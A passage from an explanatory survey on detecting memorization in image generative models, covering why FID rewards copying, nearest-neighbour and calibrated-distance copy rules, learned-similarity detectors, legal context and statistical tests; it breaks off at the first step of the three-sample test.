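# Detecting memorization in generative models, and benchmarks that score it together with sample quality

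## What is memorization in a generative model, and why do quality scores miss it?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs, songs or sentences, and is meant to produce new examples of the same kind. Sometimes it instead outputs an example it learned from, exactly or with slight changes, which researchers call memorization or copying. The scores that researchers normally use to compare models do not detect this, and the most popular one often improves when it happens.

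Four types of generative model matter here. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two neural networks train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each example into a short code and rebuild the example from it, so that random codes yield new examples. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates new images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far and writes one token at a time.

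Families of generative models differ in whether we can calculate the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to a given example. For a language model, we can calculate it exactly by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to successive tokens. VAEs and diffusion models usually give only a bound on the likelihood, and GANs give only samples, as Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023) explain in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*.

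Likelihood provides the standard check for overfitting. Before training, the developer sets aside some real examples as a held-out set and trains on the rest. If the model assigns far higher likelihood to the training set than to the held-out set, it has fitted the particular training examples rather than the distribution they came from. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) illustrates this with a simple model that places a small bell-shaped bump of width σ on every training example. As σ shrinks towards zero, the likelihood of the training set grows without limit, and the model's samples become copies of training examples. Held-out examples lie between the bumps, so their likelihood drops towards zero, and comparing the two sets reveals the overfitting.

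GANs allow no such check. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) points out that likelihood is also a poor guide to how good samples look, even when it can be computed. Researchers therefore compare image models mostly by their samples.

### Feature spaces, and three things to ask of a sample

Comparing samples requires a measure of distance between images, and raw pixel differences are a poor one. Shifting a photograph two pixels to the left changes nearly every pixel value, although the photograph looks the same. Researchers therefore pass each image through a pretrained network and represent it by a list of the network's internal activations. Distances in this feature space match visual similarity much better. The usual network is Inception-V3, which was trained to classify photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes and turns each image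 into 2,048 numbers.

Quality scores depend heavily on the network used to compute them. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, paid more than 1,000 people to judge whether individual images were real or generated, across 41 models. Outside CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images, no common score computed with Inception-V3 agreed strongly with those judgments. People rated diffusion models the most realistic on three of the four datasets, yet the standard score often ranked GANs higher. Features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large image collection, removed most of the disagreement.

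Three properties describe a set of samples. Fidelity is how real the individual samples look, diversity is how much of the data's variety they cover, and novelty is how far they differ from the training set. A model can have any of these without the others. Random static is novel but has no fidelity, and a model that repeatedly produces one realistic face has fidelity without diversity. A model that replays its whole training set has perfect fidelity and as much diversity as the training set, but no novelty. Standard quality scores measure fidelity and diversity, usually merged into one number.

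### Why a replayed training set scores zero

The dominant number is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, researchers take a batch of real images, by convention 50,000 from the training set, and a batch of generated ones, and convert both into Inception-V3 features. For each batch they calculate the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. That amounts to fitting a Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve, to each batch. The FID is the distance between the two Gaussians:

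$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here g marks the generated batch, r marks the real one, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better.

Suppose a model outputs each training image once and nothing else. Then μ_g equals μ_r, so the first term is zero. Both covariance matrices equal the same Σ, and the square root of ΣΣ is Σ, so the second term is the trace of Σ + Σ − 2Σ, which is also zero. The FID is therefore 0, the best possible value. Jiralerspong and colleagues call this model the copycat and its result "a perfect score for a useless model". A model that draws training images at random, with repeats, scores slightly above zero because the mean and covariance of its sample differ slightly from those of the training set.

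The formula contains no term for any single image, so it does not measure how close a generated image is to the training image it most resembles. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) demonstrates this with points on a plane. The Fréchet distance to the training set is almost identical whether the generated points sit right beside training points or are new samples from the same Gaussian.

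Trained diffusion models that copy can also get a better FID than models trained on just enough data to stop copying. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) reports that models trained on small datasets copied, and that their FID improved each time the dataset grew, because a larger set of memorized images covers more of the data's variety. Just past the dataset size at which copying stopped, FID got worse before it improved again, because the models had begun to produce new images and these were blurry.

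Some researchers now account for memorization when they use FID. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) treats FID as a secondary measure because reproducing images from a finite reference set can improve it. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) warns that memorization can make FID deceptively low, and uses a copy detector alongside it when choosing models. The detector found no sign of copying, but it examined only 50 generated images per model and setting. A model that copied one time in fifty would produce no copies in a sample that size more than a third of the time.

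### Why held-out images are only a partial repair

If μ_r and Σ_r are computed from held-out images instead, the copycat no longer gets exactly zero, but it still does very well. The training and held-out sets come from the same source, so their means and covariances differ only by chance, and the difference shrinks as the sets grow. The copycat therefore scores about as well as a fresh batch of real photographs would, which few models manage. Jiralerspong and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it beat the best existing models even when scored against held-out images.

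Gulrajani and colleagues give a more general argument. Suppose m samples from a model are enough to estimate some score accurately. Replace the model with a copier that has stored m² of its outputs and picks among them at random. More often than not, a batch of m picks contains no repeats, so it looks just like a batch from the original model and must score nearly the same. With a training set of 50,000 images, any score that can be estimated accurately from about 220 samples therefore can't detect a model that replays the training set. FID needs far larger batches than that, but it misses copying for a more basic reason. It reduces each batch to a mean and a covariance, and the training set already has nearly the right ones.

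Gulrajani and colleagues conclude from this that, at minimum, a useful model should come closer to the true distribution than the training set does, as measured by the benchmark's own distance. If almost no model can meet that standard under a given score, the score is a poor target, because replaying the training data is then the best strategy available.

Held-out images do help in one situation, when a developer is monitoring a single training run. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) follows a diffusion model trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and computes its FID against the full collection of 60,000, most of which the model had never seen. FID fell steadily until the model began copying, then rose slowly as its output narrowed towards the images it had memorized. A developer can treat such a rise as a warning. But a model that lost variety without copying anything would show the same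 rise, and memorization raises FID less as the memorized set grows, so the rise is of little use for comparing different models.

### Memorization, mode collapse and over-representation

Overfitting, memorization and mode collapse in generative models look similar in a summary score. Overfitting is the broadest of the three and means that the model fits its training data better than new data from the same source. Memorization is a form of overfitting that shows in the samples themselves. In mode collapse, the model loses variety by merging or dropping whole kinds of example, as when a generator of handwritten digits draws only ones and sevens.

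Meehan and colleagues distinguish data-copying from over-representation more precisely. Let P be the true distribution, Q the model's distribution, and C a region of the data space, such as all handwritten sevens. The model over-represents C if it places samples there much more often than the true distribution does, so that Q(C) − P(C) is well above zero. It is data-copying in C if its samples there are systematically closer to the training set than fresh real examples from C are.

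Two of their cases show that over-representation and copying can each occur without the other. In one, the real data come in equal parts from two Gaussians, and the model reproduces one perfectly and omits the other. It over-represents the Gaussian it learned but doesn't copy, since its samples lie no closer to the training points than new real data would. In the other case, the model outputs training examples drawn at random with replacement. Its samples cover each region in roughly the right proportion, but all of them lie at distance zero from the training set.

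Suppose the data are single numbers drawn equally from two Gaussians, centred at −3 and +3, each with variance 1. The data then have mean 0 and variance 10. A model that learned only the right-hand Gaussian has mean 3 and variance 1, so its Fréchet distance from the data is 9 + (√10 − 1)², or about 13.7. A model that resamples a large training set has a distance of almost zero. The score should be worse for a model that misses half the data, but here it ranks a pure copier far above a model that learned one of the two Gaussians.

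A single model can also have both faults. Meehan and colleagues describe a VAE trained on handwritten digits that copied training examples in one region of the data space and produced poor samples, far from the training data, in another. Averaging over the whole space can hide this, so their statistical test for copying works region by region.

Whether a sample counts as a copy depends on how distance is measured, and pixel distance is only one option. Stein and colleagues distinguish copies that nearly match a training image pixel for pixel from reconstructive memorization, in which a model reproduces the objects or layout of a training image with different pixels. Their search could not rule out a third kind, a collage of pieces from several training images.

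### Why copying matters

Memorization can leak private data. For example, a hospital might share a generative model or its output instead of patients' scans. If the model reproduces a scan, that patient's data has leaked.

*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than a hundred pending lawsuits claiming that generative AI infringes copyright. It uses "memorization" for what a model's weights encode and "extraction" for getting it out. Courts disagree on whether the weights can be a copy. An English court decided in 2025 that the image model Stable Diffusion was not one. That November, a Munich court held that OpenAI's language models did contain copies of song lyrics, as *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports. On 31 July 2026 the same court barred the music generator Suno from storing five songs and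 the refrain of a sixth as model parameters in Germany (LG München I, 2026). CMS, a law firm that tracks such cases, lists that ruling as not yet final. Lemley, who has represented defendants in some of these cases, and Cooper expect courts to find a copy in a model only where extracting the work is straightforward. If they are right, lawsuits will depend on measurements of copying.

A novelty check can mistake a copy for a discovery if it defines a match too narrowly, for crystals as for images. Microsoft's MatterGen is a diffusion model that generates new inorganic crystals, and its developers synthesised one of them, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, as proof of concept. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reanalysed their X-ray data and concluded that the material was already known. Chemists had first described it in 1971, it was in the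 reference list the developers used to check for novelty, and the training data contained three versions of it. The check missed the match because the known crystal has its two metals mixed at random over the same positions, while the model's output had them in an orderly arrangement. MatterGen did not simply reproduce a known material, since nobody had reported the exact proportions in its output. Juelsholt also found no comparable case among its other published predictions, apart from some iron oxides whose status the developers had already flagged.

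### Detecting copies and ranking models

Detecting copying means determining whether a given model copies its training set and how often. An investigator can tune a threshold to the dataset, inspect suspicious pairs by eye and take as long as needed. Ranking models on both quality and copying is harder. The scores have to be comparable across models, and Gulrajani and colleagues stress that developers will build their models with a benchmark in mind, so any easy way to get a good score becomes a target. Unlike detection, ranking also requires deciding how much image quality a developer should give up to avoid one copy in every thousand samples.

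## What does comparing samples with their nearest training examples show?

The most direct way to look for copying is to compare a generated image by eye with the training image closest to it. A match shows that the model has copied, but a mismatch tells us much less, because the result depends on how many samples someone checked, how they measured closeness, and how close to the training images the samples of a model that copies nothing would be. Numerical rules have largely replaced the visual check. They fix some of these problems but introduce false alarms.

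### Sample figures and what they leave out

Papers on image models have long shown a few samples beside their nearest training images. *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020) does so for four datasets. It searches in Inception-V3 feature space and also compares mirrored images, because training flipped images at random and the model could have memorized a flipped one. *Unleashing Transformers* (2021) finds neighbours with LPIPS, a distance computed from a network's internal activations, and presents the resulting figures as showing that its model has not overfitted.

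The usual objection is to the distance measure. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) tests this with 28-by-28-pixel crops. Moving the crop window one pixel down and one to the right hardly changed how the images looked, but it changed which training image was nearest in pixel distance. This change becomes more likely as the dataset grows. A model that stored slightly shifted training images would therefore pass the check. The paper concludes that nearest-neighbour figures can detect only the most severe overfitting. It recommends using perceptual distances and showing several neighbours per sample, and the two later papers do both.

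Even with a better distance, researchers can miss copies if they check too few samples. If one sample in a thousand is a copy, a figure of 64 samples has about a 94% chance of containing none. A researcher would need to check about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Published figures do sometimes include copies. In *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, van den Burg and Williams (2021) report that while working with CIFAR-10 they recognised several training photographs of cars in the sample figures of two well-known diffusion papers, one by Ho, Jain and Abbeel and one by Song and colleagues. One of the cars appeared twice in the same figure. They found these copies by chance and did not know whether the figures contained others.

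When a model's loss or likelihood is available, comparing it on training and held-out data gives stronger evidence about memorization than nearest-neighbour figures do. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) warns that such figures can mislead and instead estimates likelihoods, even for a GAN, using a sampling method that yields a lower bound. The GAN's estimates for training and test data stayed nearly identical throughout training, which is evidence against wholesale memorization. Both of the papers that printed neighbour figures also made such a check. But the comparison averages over a whole dataset, and van den Burg and Williams found that a VAE could memorize individual examples while the two averages agreed.

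Checking samples for copies measures how often a model copies in ordinary use, and even a large batch with no copies may miss training images the model has stored. In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) added a limited amount of noise to samples from diffusion models, let the model remove it, and repeated this hundreds of times. In one model trained on small greyscale face images, 0.1% of ordinary samples were copies, but more than 30% were after 500 cycles. The same procedure recovered training images from models whose ordinary samples contained no copies. The researchers attribute this to small regions the model had already formed around individual training images, which generation from pure noise rarely enters but repeated noising and denoising eventually finds. They trained most of these models on a few thousand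 images at most, so the size of the increase may not carry over to large systems, although the method also recovered training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### What would a model that copies nothing look like?

Figures that show samples beside their nearest training images also lack a baseline. Two images of the same kind of flower against the same green background will be close whether or not a model copied anything, so a researcher has to know how close unrelated real images are to each other.

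Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, measured how similar generated images were to their closest training images. As a baseline, they measured how similar random training images were to their closest other training images. They tested diffusion models trained on 300 and 3,000 celebrity photographs, and a published model trained on the whole collection. With 300 photographs, nearly every sample was extremely similar to a training image. With 3,000, blatant copies still occurred, but infrequently. With the full collection, the distributions of similarity for generated and training images largely overlapped, so on average the samples were no closer to the training images than the training images were to one another.

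Duplicates complicate this baseline. A small share of the celebrity photographs had near-duplicates in the collection, and every such pair makes close matches look more normal than they are. The comparison also describes the batch as a whole, so a few copies would barely change either distribution. Somepalli and colleagues therefore also checked the high-similarity end, and found no long tail of very similar samples from the full-data model.

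*PRIVET* (2025) concentrates on that far end. It fits an extreme-value distribution, a standard statistical model for the smallest or largest values in a sample, to the nearest-neighbour distances between training examples. It then treats generated samples that fall beyond that distribution as evidence of overfitting. The paper tested the method on several kinds of data, including human genomes. It notes that the result depends on the representation and distance the user picks, so a good score does not rule out leakage, though a bad one is evidence of it.

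*Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports another kind of drift. With longer training and larger models, samples become more similar to training images relative to held-out ones, without becoming less similar to the held-out images in absolute terms. A method that counts only outright copies would miss this drift, whatever threshold it used to define a copy.

### Pixel distance with a fixed cut-off

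To count copies, a researcher needs a rule that works without someone looking at every pair. The simplest computes the pixel distance to the nearest training image and calls anything below a cut-off a copy. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, use the root of the average squared difference between pixel values:

$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}{d}}$$

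Here a and b are two images, each with d values between 0 and 1, so the distance is also between 0 and 1. Saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG puts it about 0.02 from the original. Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model, generated an image only 0.031 from a training photograph when prompted with the name of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz.

For Stable Diffusion, the researchers set the cut-off at a distance of 0.15, a deliberately narrow rule. A prompt for a photograph of Barack Obama produced a recognisable portrait, but it did not count as memorization because its closest training images were all more than 0.3 away. Someone worried about likenesses or privacy might well want to count it.

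They compared the model's outputs with one another, because they could not compare every output with all 160 million training images, each of which has 786,432 pixel values. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, generated 500 images from each, and flagged a caption when at least ten of its 500 images were nearly identical. Different random starting points normally lead to different pictures, so near-identical outputs suggest that the model is reproducing a memorized image. Plain distance produced false matches here too, because many unrelated images shared a grey background, so they cut each image into 16 tiles and used the distance of the worst-matching tile. They then compared the outputs with the training images, confirmed 94 copies under the 0.15 rule, and found by eye 13 near-copies that the rule had missed. The search began with heavily duplicated images,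 and most of what it found occurred at least 100 times in the training data, so it provides little evidence about images that occur once.

The fixed cut-off did not work on CIFAR-10. The team trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of the dataset, and drew about a million samples. Even with a cut-off of 0.05, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes. They tried other measures, including distances between features from CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, but none reliably found the memorized images.

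### Distance relative to the neighbourhood

Their solution was to ask whether the nearest training image is unusually near, given how far away the other close ones are:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{cal}}(g) = \frac{\ell_2(g, t_1)}{\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell_2(g, t_k)}$$

In this formula g is the generated image, and t₁ to tₙ are the n training images closest to it, starting with the nearest. The sum divided by n is their average distance from g, and α is a scaling constant. They used n = 50 and α = 0.5 and found that the results did not depend much on either choice.

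Two of their samples show why this helps. One, a picture with a lot of sky, was not a copy, though it was only 0.06 from its nearest training image. Many other sky pictures were about as close. The other sample was a copy, 0.07 from its nearest training image, and almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away. If the copy's 50 nearest training images are 0.2 away on average, its calibrated distance is 0.07 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.7. If the sky picture's 50 nearest are 0.065 away on average, its calibrated distance is 0.06 / (0.5 × 0.065), or about 1.8.

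With this distance, Nasr and colleagues identified 1,280 different CIFAR-10 training images, about 2.5% of the dataset, among the million samples. Chen, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models*, later used 1.4 as the cut-off for this measure. Since α is 0.5, a sample counts as a copy when its nearest training image is less than 70% as far away as the 50 nearest are on average.

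The ratio rule is simpler. It divides the distance to the nearest training image by the distance to the second-nearest and marks a copy when the result is below 1/3. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, credit it to Yoon and colleagues and say that the threshold agrees with human judgments of what is memorized. For example, a sample that lies 2.1 from its nearest training image and 9.0 from the next has a ratio of 0.23, so it counts as a copy. A sample that lies 1.0 and 1.1 from its two nearest images is closer to the training set, but its ratio is 0.91, so it does not count. The second sample is in a dense region of training images, whereas the first has only one image nearby.

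The ratio rule misses perfect copies of images that appear twice in the training set. Such a copy is equally close to both duplicates, so the ratio is near 1 and the rule classifies the copy as new. The calibrated distance is less affected, because one extra duplicate hardly changes an average over 50 images. The table applies three rules to invented distances and assumes that all remaining neighbours are as far away as the last one listed.

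| Sample | Distances to nearest, second, others | Fixed cut-off of 1.5 | Ratio rule (below 1/3) | Calibrated distance (below 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in a sparse region | 2.1, 9.0, 9.0 | missed | 0.23, copy | 0.47, copy |
| New image in a crowded region | 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 | false alarm | 0.91, new | 1.82, new |
| Copy of an image stored twice | 2.1, 2.2, 9.0 | missed | 0.95, missed | 0.48, copy |

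The cars that van den Burg and Williams recognised all occur several times in CIFAR-10, with slight variations, so the ratio rule could easily miss them. The calibrated distance also fails once the duplicates outnumber the neighbours it averages over. If a training image occurs 100 times, all 50 nearest neighbours of a generated copy are the same picture, and the copy's calibrated distance is about 2, the same as for an ordinary sample. Most of the copies that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion were of images duplicated this heavily. Models are also most likely to memorize duplicated images, so anyone using either rule should remove duplicates from the reference set first.

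The two rules also differ in strictness. Gu and colleagues found no copies among 10,000 samples from a diffusion model trained on all of CIFAR-10. Chen, Liu and Xu, using the calibrated distance with its looser cut-off, found that 0.93% of the samples from another diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 were copies. The difference between the models may explain part of the gap, but a cut-off ratio of 1/3 will generally flag fewer copies than a cut-off of 70% of an average. A memorization ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

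### Nearly single-coloured images

Calibration was meant to stop plain images such as blue skies from counting as memorized, but it only partly succeeds. In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, drew 5,000 samples, and examined the ten with the lowest calibrated distance under the original settings. Most of these samples and their nearest training images were blurry and close to a single colour, and the pairs shared no detail specific to one photograph. The researchers then cut the images into patches and compared them by their worst-matching patch, as Nasr and colleagues had done with Stable Diffusion. The top ten were still nearly single-coloured.

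The pixel distance between two flat grey images is the difference in their brightness. Suppose a flat sample has brightness 0.50, the closest flat training image has brightness 0.51, the next closest has 0.54, and the 50 nearest differ from the sample by 0.05 on average. The ratio is then 0.25 and the calibrated distance is 0.4, so both rules mark the sample as a copy, although the two images have only a similar shade of grey in common. Comparing patches does not help, because the difference is the same in every patch.

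This demonstration does not show that the earlier count of 1,280 was wrong. Nasr and colleagues found roughly one new memorized image per 820 samples, so 5,000 samples might contain about six. With so few true copies, a handful of false alarms can easily fill the top of the list. Nasr and colleagues also printed all 1,280 images in their paper, so readers can judge them. But Kriplani and colleagues show that a researcher who reports a count from the calibrated distance without looking at the flagged pairs may be counting false alarms, such as images of skies. As an alternative, they give every training image a border in a random shade of grey and test whether the model can recall the shade.

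### Learned similarity

Pixel rules can only find copies that line up pixel by pixel. They miss cases where a model reproduces a particular sofa from a training photograph under a different painting. To detect this reconstructive memorization, researchers compare images using neural network features that change little with position, size and colour. They take the dot product of the two images' feature vectors, and a higher value means the images are more alike.

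The results depend heavily on which network is used to compare the images. Somepalli and colleagues counted a generated image as replicating content if it contains an object that appears identically in a training image, apart from the minor changes that data augmentation would produce. They compared ten feature extractors on ten datasets. Five were real collections for image search, with tasks such as finding other photographs of the same building. The other five imitated copying, for example by pasting part of one photograph into another, or by keeping a small square of a photograph and having a diffusion model fill in the remaining 80%. They scored the extractors by mean average precision, which reaches 100 when every true match ranks above everything else.

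SSCD is a network trained specifically to recognise copied images after heavy editing, while CLIP learned to match pictures with text. On the image whose surroundings a diffusion model had generated, SSCD scored 96 and CLIP scored 9. On the Paris landmarks, CLIP scored 69 and SSCD scored 46. CLIP features are good at detecting that two pictures show the same thing, but a generated picture of a dog will show the same thing as thousands of training pictures without copying any of them.

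DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, did about as well as SSCD overall once the researchers changed how they compared its features. Ordinary similarity compares whole images. If a generated scene takes a car from one photograph and a tree from another, it cannot be very close to both unless the photographs are close to each other. The researchers therefore split each feature vector into chunks, compared matching chunks, and kept the highest similarity. This could, at least in principle, find the collages that Stein and colleagues could not rule out. DINO with this comparison found more varied matches in Stable Diffusion's output, while SSCD tended to find matches that were close in pixels.

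They then generated 9,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using random captions from its training data, and searched 12 million training images for matches. About 170 of the generated images, or 1.88%, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to some training image. Among these, they saw a significant amount of copying, sometimes of the whole scene and sometimes of only the background. Adding the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced the same sofa about a fifth of the time. None of the 9,000 images matched the training image whose caption had served as the prompt, so comparing each sample only with that image would have revealed no copying.

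That number is now widely cited, and it describes one model from 2022. It probably underestimates that model's copying, because the search covered only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data. For instance, the source of the model's version of *The Scream* is outside the images searched. On the other hand, the researchers note that real captions may trigger more copying than ordinary prompts do.

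### The 0.5 threshold and where it holds

Somepalli and colleagues chose not to settle on a definition of copying and used a score of 0.5 to select which pairs to show. Later papers made this threshold a convention. Chen, Liu and Xu adopt it for object-level memorization, and Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, treat a score above 0.5 as a sign that the model may have memorized an image. Jain and colleagues also warn of false positives when the texts paired with the generated and real images are very similar.

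In the original study, Somepalli and colleagues also tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, drawing 1,000 samples from each of 100 classes. No similarity exceeded 0.65, and when they checked the highest-scoring pairs by hand, they found very similar images but no exact copies. The highest scores came from classes such as theatre curtains and bananas, whose images all look much alike. A cut-off of 0.5, which picked out real copying in Stable Diffusion's output, could well have produced false alarms for this model.

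SSCD was also trained on ImageNet photographs, and Kriplani and colleagues argue for using it only on similar datasets, such as ImageNet itself or large web collections. They point out that perceptual measures fail on CIFAR-10. For a small or specialised dataset, they suggest training a feature network on the data or fine-tuning SSCD on it, then checking samples by hand, but they say the choice of measure for such data is largely unexplored. A researcher with chest X-rays, for example, therefore has no ready-made detector with a known error rate.

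Searching a large training set introduces a further weakness. Chen, Liu and Xu wanted the best SSCD match in LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images, but could not compute SSCD similarity to all of it. They used CLIP to shortlist 1,000 candidates per sample and applied SSCD only to those. This is sensible when the whole image is a copy. But CLIP was very poor at finding photographs from a surviving fragment, so the shortlist may leave out the source of a partial copy, and SSCD would then miss it.

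### A 2026 detector and its measured gain

In *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*, Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026) try to improve on SSCD by combining several kinds of features. Their detector, ADMCD, takes local features from one network, overall content from CLIP and texture from a third network, and fuses them with a small transformer. It counts a pair of images as a copy if the similarity of their fused features exceeds 0.938. Another threshold separates near-exact copies from images that imitate only the style.

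The main evidence for ADMCD's robustness is a test in which the researchers damaged a generated image and measured how closely it still resembled its training match. Before any damage, the pair's similarity score was 0.974 with ADMCD and 0.680 with SSCD. Under five kinds of noise and blur, ADMCD's score stayed at 0.871 or above, while SSCD's fell as low as 0.407. The researchers interpret this as a clear gain in stability.

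The gain is much smaller under each detector's own cut-off. Across ten kinds of damage, including flips, crops and rotation, ADMCD's score stayed above its cut-off of 0.938 for three (blur, a crop and a rotation), and SSCD's stayed above its cut-off of 0.5 for two. In another example, ADMCD scored a sample's best match at 0.959 and the next four candidates between 0.850 and 0.878, so 0.871 is about the score it gives a picture that is merely similar. ADMCD's scores are compressed towards the top of the scale, so a score that looks high need not mean a copy. For a different pair, seven of ten damaged versions stayed above ADMCD's cut-off, but the paper gives no SSCD scores for comparison.

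These are single pairs of images. The full test set had 1,200 pairs, of which only about 25 were near-exact copies and about 200 were style copies. The researchers appear to have chosen the threshold on the same set, and they report no accuracy for SSCD on it. ADMCD's ability to separate style imitation from copying could be useful, but there is not yet good evidence that it detects copies more accurately than SSCD.

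### Turning many distances into one figure

With any distance measure, testing a model produces thousands of values, one per sample. Researchers usually report a single number, commonly the 95th percentile of the similarities, the highest similarity, or the share of samples beyond a threshold.

The 95th percentile of similarity is the level that only the most similar 5% of samples exceed. If fewer than 5% of samples are copies, removing all of them can leave this number unchanged. For example, Chen, Liu and Xu modified how a CIFAR-10 diffusion model generates images, steering it away from training images during sampling. By the calibrated distance, where higher means less copying, the 95th-percentile value rose only from 1.58 to 1.61. But the share of samples below the cut-off of 1.4 fell from 0.93% to zero, and the distance for the closest single match rose from 0.51 to 1.47.

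Their results for Stable Diffusion show problems with the other summaries. The values are SSCD similarities, so here lower is better. The middle rows are earlier methods that alter the prompt or its encoding.

| Method | 95th percentile | Highest | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, unmodified | 0.91 | 0.93 | 44.85% | 59.23% |
| Noise added to the encoded prompt | 0.91 | 0.94 | 42.75% | 58.18% |
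| Caption words repeated | 0.79 | 0.85 | 26.45% | 40.93% |
| Random words inserted | 0.61 | 0.84 | 15.07% | 26.75% |
| Steering away from training images | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.00% | 7.07% |

Repeating caption words and inserting random ones give almost the same highest similarity, 0.85 and 0.84, but repeating words leaves nearly twice as many copies. The maximum depends on a single sample, so it shows the worst case but not how often copying occurs.

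The share above a threshold is the most informative of the three, but the last row shows a weakness. The steering method computes the same similarity that the evaluation uses and acts whenever it gets too high, so its samples are likely to end up below the threshold. The highest remaining value is 0.47, just below the customary 0.5, and 7.07% of samples are still above 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the same setting removed every sample below 1.4 but reduced the share below 1.6 only from 5.78% to 4.34%. A stronger setting reduced both looser counts to zero. Cases like this support Kriplani and colleagues' recommendation to report counts at several thresholds.

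The table also gives a copy rate of 44.85% for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, whereas Somepalli and colleagues found 1.88% for the same version with the same detector and cut-off. Chen, Liu and Xu searched a far larger part of the training data, and they list the prompts, the number of images generated and the scope of the search among the settings that affect copy rates. Copy rates for text-to-image models are therefore comparable only within one study, where these settings stay fixed.

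## How does a statistical test detect copying?

A statistical test can detect copying without a threshold that defines a copy. Counting copies requires such a threshold, and the count depends heavily on which one is chosen. The test compares how close a model's samples lie to the training set with how close they would lie if the model had copied nothing, and it gives the probability that chance would produce a difference at least that large. The simplest test uses only generated and training examples, and it misses most copying. Adding held-out examples as a baseline makes the test much more sensitive.

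### The two-sample nearest-neighbour test

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples could have come from the same distribution. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) train a classifier to tell real examples from generated ones, then measure its accuracy on examples held out from training. If both sets come from the same distribution, the accuracy should stay near 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√N) for N test examples. An accuracy of 55% on 1,000 test examples is about three standard deviations above 50%, which is strong evidence that the distributions differ.

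Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, use a nearest-neighbour classifier. They mix equal numbers of training and generated images and predict that each image has the same label, real or generated, as its nearest neighbour in the rest of the mixture. With this classifier, an accuracy below 50% is also informative, because it can indicate copying. If a model outputs every training image exactly once, each training image's nearest neighbour is its copy and each copy's nearest neighbour is its original, so every prediction is wrong and the accuracy is 0%.

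Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the test's accuracy separately for real and generated images, because copying should lower both while mode collapse lowers only one. When a GAN's samples cluster around a few typical images, many real images have a generated image as their nearest neighbour, so accuracy on real images is low. The generated images mostly have one another as neighbours, so accuracy on them is high. Like other distance-based checks, the test needs a feature space, because in pixel space it treated real images shifted by a few pixels as a different distribution.

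In practice the accuracy approaches zero only if the model reproduces nearly all of the training set almost exactly. Meehan and colleagues point out that if a model draws training examples at random, with replacement, a batch the size of the training set will include only about 63% of them. The other 37% have no copy in the mixture, so their nearest neighbours can easily be other real examples.

Requiring equal numbers causes a bigger problem. Generating as many samples as there are training examples often takes too much computation, so researchers compare a smaller batch with a random subset of the training set. With 50,000 training images and 10,000 samples, the subset contains only one training image in five. A sample that copies an image outside the subset has no original to match, so the test treats it as new. In an experiment with these numbers, Meehan and colleagues found that the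 models that copied most had accuracies closest to the ideal 50%.

One remedy, advised by Lopez-Paz and Oquab, is to run the test twice, comparing the samples first with the training set and then with held-out examples. A model that has not overfitted should get similar results from both. Xu and colleagues simulated overfitting by mixing training images with unseen ones, and the gap between the two results widened as the share of training images rose. When they applied such checks to two early kinds of GAN, they found overfitting only with very small training sets. But this procedure still compares samples with whichever training images are in the mixture, so subsampling weakens it too.

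### The three-sample test

Meehan and colleagues measure the distance from each sample to its nearest neighbour in the whole training set, so no original can be missing. They then do the same for held-out examples, which show how close to the training set new real data normally lie. The test uses three sets: the training set T, n held-out examples and m generated samples. It has four steps:

1. Find the distance from each held-out example and each generated sample to its nearest training example.
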